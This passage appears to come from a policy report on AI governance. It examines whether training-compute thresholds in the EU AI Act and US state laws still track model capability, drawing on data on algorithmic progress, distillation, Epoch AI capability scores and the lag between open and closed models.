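Optimizers may be another case. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that AdamW's gain over SGD was the same at each size tested. But *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) presents a newer optimizer whose advantage over AdamW grows with scale, reaching about 1.4×, or about 29% less compute for the same result. That is small compared with the rates in dispute.

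Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own tests, on language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They predicted that some methods would help at any scale and others only with more compute. Multi-query attention and sparse attention, which reduce the memory or work needed to relate tokens to one another, were in the second group.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
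|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, with a faster attention routine | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Sparse and multi-query attention did improve with model size, but only from harmful to roughly neutral. The methods that Sanderson and colleagues class as independent of compute lost much of their advantage when the model doubled in size, which looks like scale dependence in the opposite direction. Two sizes are too few to establish either trend. They also stopped training after 50,000 of the about 600,000 steps in a full run, so the test covers only early training. Their results for the larger model are also hard to reconcile, because they report a lower loss than the baseline's for both attention methods, which should have produced a gain above 1× under their own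 definition.

Henry Josephson, one of the team, estimated in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent inventions account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain so far. He still thought that compute-independent inventions made compute thresholds harder to define, since models could become significantly more capable below the expected FLOP level. This distinction is the right one for a fixed threshold. Although the Transformer may dominate the history of the field, several ordinary 1.5× gains that work at 10^24 FLOP would do more to erode a threshold today.

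### A competition at fixed size

The best record of progress in small runs is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition. Since 2024, contestants have tried to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, using the same training data and eight H100 chips. Each record comes with its code and training curve. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses these records to estimate that the FLOP needed has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2019. Nearly all of the time saved came from performing fewer operations rather than using the chips better, so the speed records are a fair guide to FLOP.

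At 1.6× a year, the compute needed for a given capability would take almost five years to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, compared with about one year at Ho's 10×. Gundlach notes that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* implies nearly the same rate, 1.58× a year, for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP. But the 1.58× figure includes the switch from LSTMs, while the speedrun started with a Transformer, so the match is weaker support than it seems. Over 2019 to 2023, which both methods cover, the paper's experiments imply a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun 6.77×. Gundlach calls the agreement between the annual rates "suspiciously close" and suggests that tuning for the contest inflated the speedrun figure, while the experiments probably missed some inventions.

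The speedrun gains do not grow with scale. They look similar in models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters and are slightly larger in the smaller models. The competition's founder has acknowledged that some of the records use tricks that work only at one model size. Gundlach also concedes that the earlier paper may have found gains that grow with scale or stay constant because it tested inventions that had lasted, which are the ones that kept working at larger scales.

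### How much of the progress is algorithmic

The speedrun holds the data fixed, but developers who want to match an old capability have no reason to. Gundlach estimates that including better data, and better use of it, raises the rate from 1.6× to about 2.2× a year. That estimate comes from comparing GPT-2 with later copies on one benchmark, HellaSwag, and some of the improvement comes from not repeating the same text many times in training.

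Byrnes divides what people call algorithmic progress into five parts. He says he is far from an expert and wrote the breakdown quickly, but it helps show which gains can lower a FLOP count.

- **The core learning method.** Apart from the Transformer itself, he guesses that improvements since 2018 add up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year.
- **Methods for handling long texts.** He considers these very important but has no number for them.
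- **Optimizations for particular hardware.** These save time and money, for example by using less precise numbers, but a FLOP count mostly ignores them. They also have a ceiling, because a chip can't be more than fully busy.
- **Data.** This includes text that companies pay experts to write, synthetic text and distillation from stronger models.
- **New kinds of training and use.** Examples are training on human feedback, reasoning at length, and access to tools. Byrnes does not count these as efficiency.

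A commenter disagreed with the last part, arguing that a small model with such training can match a larger one without it. The commenter is right when it comes to thresholds, because the law is about what a model can do for a given amount of compute.

Byrnes checked his breakdown against nanochat, a recent open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of 6× from cheaper chips, 5× from learning methods, 2.5× from hardware optimizations and 8× from data. Only the learning methods and data reduce the number of operations, so the saving in FLOP would be 40-fold over seven years, or 1.7× a year. The split is a guess, although its factors multiply to the right total. GPT-2's training compute is also far below any legal threshold.

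The low estimate for learning methods drew objections too. One commenter listed many techniques in recent Chinese models that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* had not tested, and estimated that one of them, an optimizer called Muon, gave a gain of about 2×. A member of the paper's team replied that these techniques mattered but that the paper covered only 2012 to mid-2023, the period of Ho and colleagues' estimate. The small gains it found at small scale are therefore not evidence about methods that developers have adopted since.

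Data may account for the largest part of the gains. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares changes in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, a recent openly documented model, with changes in open training text between 2019 and 2025. The changes in text made the larger difference, but Patel and Han call it naive to infer that better data engineering explains most progress from 2019 to 2024. Beren Millidge's essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* makes the stronger claim in its title.

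Better data does not obviously favour large runs. Forethought cites a paper in which the benefit of filtering out poor text shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. If that is right, small developers gain the most from filtering. Distillation also lowers the compute needed to catch up, but it does little for the developer in front. Ho points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce existing capabilities with less compute but can't produce higher ones at 10^25.

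### What small developers can expect

Ho compares two models trained well above toy scale. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3, roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but scores much higher on MMLU, a 57-subject test. Using the relationship between compute and score among OpenAI's older models, he estimates that this improvement is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 2 to 5 each year. Both models used about a thirtieth of the compute set by the EU threshold, so substantial gains do reach runs well below it. The comparison doesn't separate gains due to algorithms from gains due to data.

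The Llama models hint at the same conclusion. Ho and colleagues assumed that progress does not change k, the capability that extra compute adds, and left the alternative for future work. If newer methods favoured large runs, k should rise from one generation of models to the next. But k was lowest for Llama 3.1, the newest of the three families, which means its small models improved the most. This evidence is weak because each family has only a few models and Llama 3.1 may have used distillation, but it does not support the idea that recent gains mainly reach large developers.

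Forethought draws an optimistic conclusion about a hard cap on the size of training runs. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, its notes compare a 21,400-fold efficiency gain when compute grows as it did historically with a 155-fold gain when compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would then double about every 13 months at fixed compute, instead of every 7. If past gains depended on larger runs, the usual estimate of 3× a year overstates how fast the compute needed for a capability would fall below a cap, and there is less need to restrict research in addition to capping runs.

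The 13-month doubling time depends on the period chosen. Forethought spreads the 155× gain over 2017 to 2025, whereas Gundlach spreads it over 2012 to 2023, which makes the doubling time 18 months. Most of the gain comes from the one-time switch to Transformers, and without it the doubling time would be much longer over either period. Forethought also warns that past progress may be a poor guide, because larger runs could reveal methods that nobody would notice at today's scale. Progress at a fixed but high level of compute could therefore be faster than the record suggests.

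The inference is weaker for post-training. Forethought thinks it likely that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and produced the current reasoning models, works poorly below some scale, because a model that almost never succeeds is rarely rewarded. Forethought has no measurements of how the gain changes with compute. If the guess is right, a developer with 10^22 FLOP can't reproduce a reasoning model just by following its training recipe, but may still be able to train a model on the finished model's answers.

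That possibility depends on whether the line is a cap or only triggers legal duties. Under a worldwide cap that held, nobody would train a new model above the line for smaller developers to learn from. Under the EU Act, the largest developers can keep training at 10^26 FLOP and beyond, and smaller developers can keep distilling from their models' outputs. For capabilities that first appear above 10^25 FLOP, the slow rates Gundlach found at fixed data are therefore closer to a lower limit than a forecast. Scher's median of 16× a year, which includes distillation, is closer to what small developers have achieved in practice, though it rests on few models. Scale dependence gives the most protection far below the line, around 10^22 FLOP, where a developer would have to match a frontier model using a ten-thousandth of its compute.

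## How well training compute predicts the capability of released models

The estimates so far describe trends across many models, but a threshold applies to one model at a time, so it also matters whether the model with more training compute is usually the more capable one. Epoch AI publishes training-compute figures alongside scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the regularly updated version of the Rosetta Stone scale, so anyone can compare the two for several dozen models. For scale, Epoch AI calculates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on the index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

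### Sixteen models on one scale

The table lists 16 models from Epoch AI's data, ordered by training compute. Meta disclosed the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. The others are estimates, and Epoch AI grades its data on each model as confident, likely or speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the compute figure | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Estimate, speculative | 147.4 |
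| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Estimate, likely | 137.7 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Estimate, likely | 139.2 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Estimate, speculative | 150.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Disclosed | 129.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Estimate, likely | 142.0 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Estimate, likely | 126.0 |
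| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Estimate, speculative | 144.9 |
| *EU threshold* | | *10^25* | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Estimate, likely | None listed |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Estimate, likely | 148.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Estimate, confident | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Estimate, likely | 146.5 |
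| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | 4.1 × 10^24 | Estimate, likely | 130.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Estimate, confident | 139.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Estimate, confident | 133.1 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10^23 | Estimate, confident | 131.2 |

Small differences in score mean little, because the uncertainty interval for a recent model typically runs from about 3 points below its score to 7 above. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, the index switched to a new statistical method in November 2026, so later scores may not be exactly comparable with these.

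No sourced estimate of training compute seems to be public for any closed frontier model released in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top of the index in September 2026 with a score of 166, but Epoch AI's table has no compute figure for it, or for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. People outside the companies therefore cannot check whether the relationship between compute and capability in older models still holds for the models that matter most to regulators.

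### Strong over three years, weak within one

Epoch AI's data include both a capability index score and training compute for at least 63 models released between February 2023 and January 2026, counting updated versions separately. Across these models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of training compute is 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Differences in compute therefore account for about 60% of the variation in scores. The index does not use compute data, so the correlation is not a result of how the index is constructed.

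Within a single year the picture changes:

| Year of release | Models | Correlation between compute and score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18 | 0.88 |
| 2024 | 24 | 0.74 |
| 2025 | 20 | 0.27 |

Part of the fall in correlation comes from which models have data. The 2023 group includes many small models, and its largest used about 900 times as much compute as its smallest. In 2025, 14 of the 20 models used between 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a correlation is harder to see among models so close in size. The 2025 correlation of 0.27 would be 0.54 without Grok 3 and GPT-4.5. With only 20 models, the 95% interval around 0.27 runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the true relationship could be moderately strong or absent.

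Release date was a better predictor of capability in 2025, with a correlation of about 0.66. Over longer periods the two are hard to separate because newer models also tend to be larger. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) had this problem in its analysis of 58 models of known compute. It extracted the main factor behind their scores on many benchmarks and measured how much that factor shrank after adjusting for other variables. Adjusting for release date alone reduced the factor's share of the common variation by 16.5 percentage points. Adjusting for date and compute together reduced it by only 9.3 points, so compute added no explanatory power. The paper suggests that date and compute split the variation they share.

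The largest models of 2025 mostly came out early in the year, so a regression can separate the effect of compute from that of release date. Fitted to the 20 scores, it gives about 14 points for a release one year later and only about 3 for ten times the compute. Compute makes a much larger difference when the training recipe stays the same. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 used 32 times the training compute of the 8-billion version and scored 129.1 against 115.5, or about 9 points for each tenfold increase. The gap between 3 and 9 points suggests that the developers with the largest runs in 2025 were getting less out of each operation than some of their competitors.

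Scores also depend on how much compute a model may use when it answers, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows by varying the token budget on several benchmarks. Training compute does not include this inference compute.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-5 just over five months after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about a sixth of the training compute and scored 12 points higher, a gain equal to most of a year's progress at the frontier. Both compute figures are uncertain, but Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more (*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025).

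Epoch AI's explanation is post-training, which until recently used only a small fraction of training compute. Around September 2024, researchers found techniques for training reasoning models that made tripling the post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the much larger pre-training budget. Epoch AI estimates from limited data that the saving is roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result for $20 million and $2 million.

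OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and because it faced pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic's coding models. Josh You of Epoch AI says in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by the news site Transformer, that he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

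There is little sign that GPT-4.5's pre-training went wrong. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as its extra pre-training compute over GPT-4 would predict. The result is similar on Epoch AI's index, where GPT-4.5 scored 11.7 points higher than GPT-4 with 18 times as much compute. That is about 9 points per tenfold increase, the same as within the Llama 3.1 family. But GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4, and if methods had also improved severalfold in each of those years, it should have done considerably better than compute alone predicts. GPT-4's score is too uncertain, with an interval from 121.5 to 134, to conclude much from this.

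The comparison suggests that training compute is a better predictor of how capable a model could become than of how capable it is at release. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the highest performance that openly available models with a given amount of compute tend to reach after post-training. This ceiling rose consistently with compute. The scores of the pre-trained models often did not, and some models scored lower than others trained with less compute. The ceiling is useful to regulators because other developers may post-train an open model further after its release, but it is less useful for ranking different companies' finished products.

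Epoch AI's newer figures put GPT-5's training compute at about an eighth of Grok 4's, not the fifth given in the Rosetta Stone paper. The two models' scores are 147.4 and 150.0, with intervals that overlap almost entirely. Epoch AI labels both compute estimates speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a combined factor of more than seven for GPT-5 to have used more compute than Grok 4. Epoch AI also thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

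Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5 were all trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's presumption of systemic risk would have covered all four. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the level in Biden's revoked order, would have covered Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 but not GPT-5, the most capable of the four.

The reversal between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 may have been temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would soon use a large share of total training compute, and further gains would again require larger training runs. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders cannot check this prediction because they have no compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

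The training compute of the best models has grown much more slowly than that of the largest. Epoch AI notes that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the compute of the largest runs grew about 5× a year.

### DeepSeek and the models below 10^25

Pairs of models on opposite sides of 10^25 FLOP are a bigger problem for the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, used a third of the threshold compute and about a twelfth as much as Llama 3.1 405B. It came out five months after the Llama model and scored 4 points higher.

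The formula of six operations per parameter per token shows where the saving comes from. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, compared with 405 billion for the Llama model. By this formula, its 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP corresponds to about 15 trillion tokens of text, almost the same amount that Meta used. Nearly all of the difference in compute therefore comes from the number of parameters used for each token.

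DeepSeek then trained V3 to reason and released the result as R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI's compute estimate rises by only 6%, from 3.3 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but the score rises by 6.7 points. At the rate within the Llama 3.1 family, a gain of that size would have taken more than five times the compute. R1 scored 3 points below OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI guesses took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about ten times as much as R1. For that guess, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training.

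Some models trained with nearly the same compute have very different scores. Llama 4 Scout used 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2, released eight months later, used 4.2 × 10^24 and scored 16 points higher, more than a year's progress at the frontier. Other models have nearly the same score despite very different compute. Phi-4 scored 131.2 and the December 2024 version of Grok-2 scored 130.8, although Epoch AI estimates that Grok-2 used 32 times as much compute. Phi-4's score may overstate its capability, since the index consists of benchmarks that developers can tune their models for.

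The 10^25 line only partly separates the strongest models from the rest. Of the 20 models from 2025, the two with the highest scores, GPT-5 and Grok 4, were above the line, and the next four were below it. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, outscored 13 of the 14 models in the data that are above the line, including Grok 4, which used 86 times as much compute. Many of those 14 are from 2023 and 2024, so this is mostly the erosion one would expect from falling compute requirements, although Grok 4 was only six months old when Kimi K2.5 was released.

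DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated training compute, 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, is 3% below the threshold. Outside estimates based on public information are not nearly precise enough to establish whether the model is above or below it.

### Compute that a small model borrows from its teacher

Some of the apparent efficiency of small models comes from distillation, because counts of their training compute usually leave out the compute that went into the teacher model. A later model can therefore look far more efficient than an earlier one partly because the earlier one had no stronger model to learn from.

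In a well-documented case of distillation, DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the output of R1, the teacher model. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of R1 and of Qwen2.5-32B, the largest of the models trained this way, at 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP each. The distilled 32B model therefore took about that much compute if the teacher's training is excluded and twice as much if it is included. If the teacher had used as much training compute as GPT-4.5, including it would have multiplied the total by more than 100.

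Epoch AI leaves open whether a student model's training compute should include the compute used to train its teacher. The answer depends on the purpose of the count. Leaving the teacher out makes sense for estimating how much compute the next developer will need, because the teacher already exists. Including it makes sense for judging whether a capability could have appeared without any large training run, but adding the full amount to every student would count the same run many times. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training text, which is normally much less than the compute used to train the model that wrote the text.

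How much a student saves is uncertain. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the DeepSeek experiment implies that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, and by several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of maths problems. The large difference between the two tests suggests that the savings are partly specific to particular benchmarks. The evidence across many tasks is thinner:

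- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, judging by how fast they run. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. On the capabilities index GPT-5 mini is 4.4 points behind, and Epoch AI notes that mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

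One case counts tokens and the other counts parameters, so neither measures compute directly. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer come close to broad frontier capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

Savings also shrink as the student gets smaller. Epoch AI lists the scores of R1 and its students on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and on the two benchmarks above:

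| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, the smallest student model keeps most of its teacher's score with about 4% of the parameters, but it loses more than half of the teacher's score on the other two tests. A regulator who looked only at MATH would therefore underestimate how much capability depends on size. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model 100 times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of capabilities.

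Distillation on this scale can't account for the widest gaps between models. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with 86 times less compute, and even a fivefold saving would leave a factor of 17 unexplained. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of distilling from Claude's outputs, but nobody has published an estimate of how much compute that would have saved.

A developer that follows others can use their research as well as their models' outputs. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and a developer that already knows an approach works can skip some of the failures. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments, although its final training run was smaller. The savings for followers are limited, since MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, still use much more compute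 for experiments than for final training runs.

### How soon open models catch up

Without compute estimates for the newest models, researchers can instead gauge how quickly capabilities spread by measuring how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open models since January had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

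The four-month estimate in *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* depends on a lenient rule. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open model's central score to be at least as high would lengthen the lag to six months. That is closer to the lag of about seven months implied by the 8-point gap, since the frontier gains 14 points a year.

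Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post warns that its data are imperfect, and that the private results may exaggerate the gap if testers ran open models through hosting companies that degraded their performance.

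For cyberattacks, one of the dangers that worry regulators most, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI used two kinds of test:

- On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.
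- On a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months before that was not itself at the cyber frontier.

AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests, and says the results don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Newer measurements are nearer the longer end of AISI's range. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its cyber index, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)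 judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model for cyberattacks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

A lag in months does not measure training compute, and Epoch AI's data has no compute estimate for most of the leading open models of 2026, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. An exception is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with compute just below the EU threshold. On AISI's short tasks, it matched a closed frontier model that was five months old.

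## What the thresholds in law say and how they can be changed

Training compute is now a poor guide to which of a year's models is strongest, and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. How much this weakens a law depends on its other provisions. The EU can apply its strictest rules to a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can change that threshold without a new act of parliament. Three American states have written a threshold of 10^26 FLOP into their statutes, and changing it normally takes another vote of the legislature.

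### How the EU classifies a model

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 51* provides two ways for a model to get that status:

- It has high-impact capabilities, according to technical tools such as benchmarks.
- The Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

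Under the first way, the legal test is whether the model has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that it does if training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

Article 3 of the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models. *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, describes them as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises whenever a developer releases a more capable model. The definition doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced, or how recent they must be.

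Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The duty can therefore arise before training ends, as the law firm Freshfields points out in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

The duty to notify covers any model with high-impact capabilities, even one trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A developer that matched the best models with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would also have to notify. But it would have little to check its model against, because Article 51 specifies no benchmark or score.

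When notifying the Commission, the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The argument has to be about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

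The word "exceptionally" suggests that few providers should succeed, but the number with a reasonable case will grow. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with almost four times the threshold compute, yet it scored 21 points below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at the frontier. The provider of a new model with the same compute and score could fairly say that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones.

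The Commission can designate an efficient model that falls below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, and the training compute, which the Commission may also infer from cost, time or energy use. Recital 111 adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission notes in its guidance on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

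The Act's existing remedy for erosion is designation, which lets the Commission add one efficient model without changing the threshold for everyone else. This is slow because the Commission has to find out about the model and then justify the designation under the criteria. Providers of designated models can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision if they have new reasons, and again six months after a refusal. Article 52 gives no such right to providers whose models are in the category because of their compute.

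### Whether the number should rise or fall

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" so that it reflects the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments that could make a change necessary. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it.

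The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold. GPT-4 led the field in March 2023 with an index score of 126, and GPT-6 Astra led it in September 2026 with 166. A new model that only equalled GPT-4 would be three and a half years behind, but if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the Act would presume that it matched the most advanced models. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that updates are meant to ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". That aim is hard to reconcile with Kumar and Manning's forecast that 77 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026.

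It is less clear how far the threshold should rise. The definition concerns the most capable models, whose training compute has grown much more slowly than that of the largest runs. A threshold that tracked the most capable models would therefore rise much less than one that tracked the largest runs.

Under a relative definition, algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold only if some developers get much more out of each operation than the leading developers do. If every developer had the better algorithms, the best model would improve as much as the rest, and matching it would still take about as much compute as its developer had used.

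Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 five months later, using about a tenth of the compute by Epoch AI's estimates. If a model only has to match the leader from five months earlier, the threshold would have to be below 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to cover Kimi K2.5. If it has to match the best model of its own month, Kimi K2.5 probably falls short, and its efficiency is no reason to lower the threshold. The definition doesn't settle which comparison applies, so the Commission could defend either.

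The Act's definitions give the Commission better grounds for moving the threshold with the frontier than for lowering it to keep an old danger in scope. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models describe systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models". On a literal reading, a model that can help a novice make a pathogen would stop qualifying as a systemic risk once the frontier had moved far enough ahead, even if it was still as dangerous.

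Recital 111 leaves the Commission some room, because it also says that thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and the associated risk. No single FLOP figure is likely to meet that standard, since the correlation between compute and score was only 0.27 among the models of 2025. The recital therefore supports adding benchmarks more than it supports any particular number. The Commission's 2024 answers also mention additional thresholds as an option. One threshold could then follow the frontier while a lower one covered efficient models.

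### The Commission's 2025 guidelines

On 18 July 2025, the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets the Act, which introduce a second, much lower compute figure. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images from text or video from text. Providers of such models have duties such as publishing a summary of the training data, but these are lighter than the duties for models with systemic risk.

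The Commission raised the figure tenfold within a few months. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, shows that a working paper released for consultation earlier in 2025 had proposed 10^22. PPC Land reports that the Commission's experts looked at eight example models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which took 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. They treated 10^23 as the typical compute for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. At six operations per parameter per token, such a model would reach 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more text than Meta used for Llama 3.1.

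Falling compute requirements can erode the lower threshold as well as the higher one. If requirements keep falling, developers will be able to train models with GPT-3's abilities using less than 10^23 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3.

Since these guidelines aren't legally binding, the European Commission can revise the 10^23 figure without the approval of the European Parliament or the national governments. It can't change the 10^25 figure this way, because that figure is in the Act itself. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

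The Commission counts cumulative compute toward both thresholds, including compute used for fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. This limits one kind of erosion, because a developer who replaces some pre-training with a long period of reinforcement learning has to count the compute used for both.

Companies that modify someone else's model take on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, as a Commission spokesperson explained in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The spokesperson's reason was that many European businesses adapt existing models and should not have to meet every obligation after a small change.

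A company could make a model much more capable while staying below that line. Turning DeepSeek's V3 into the reasoning model R1 took only about 6% of V3's training compute. If another company had done the same work, the one-third rule would not have applied to it.

The rule is also looser for larger models. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it and stay under the one-third threshold, even though that much compute exceeds the threshold for a whole new model.

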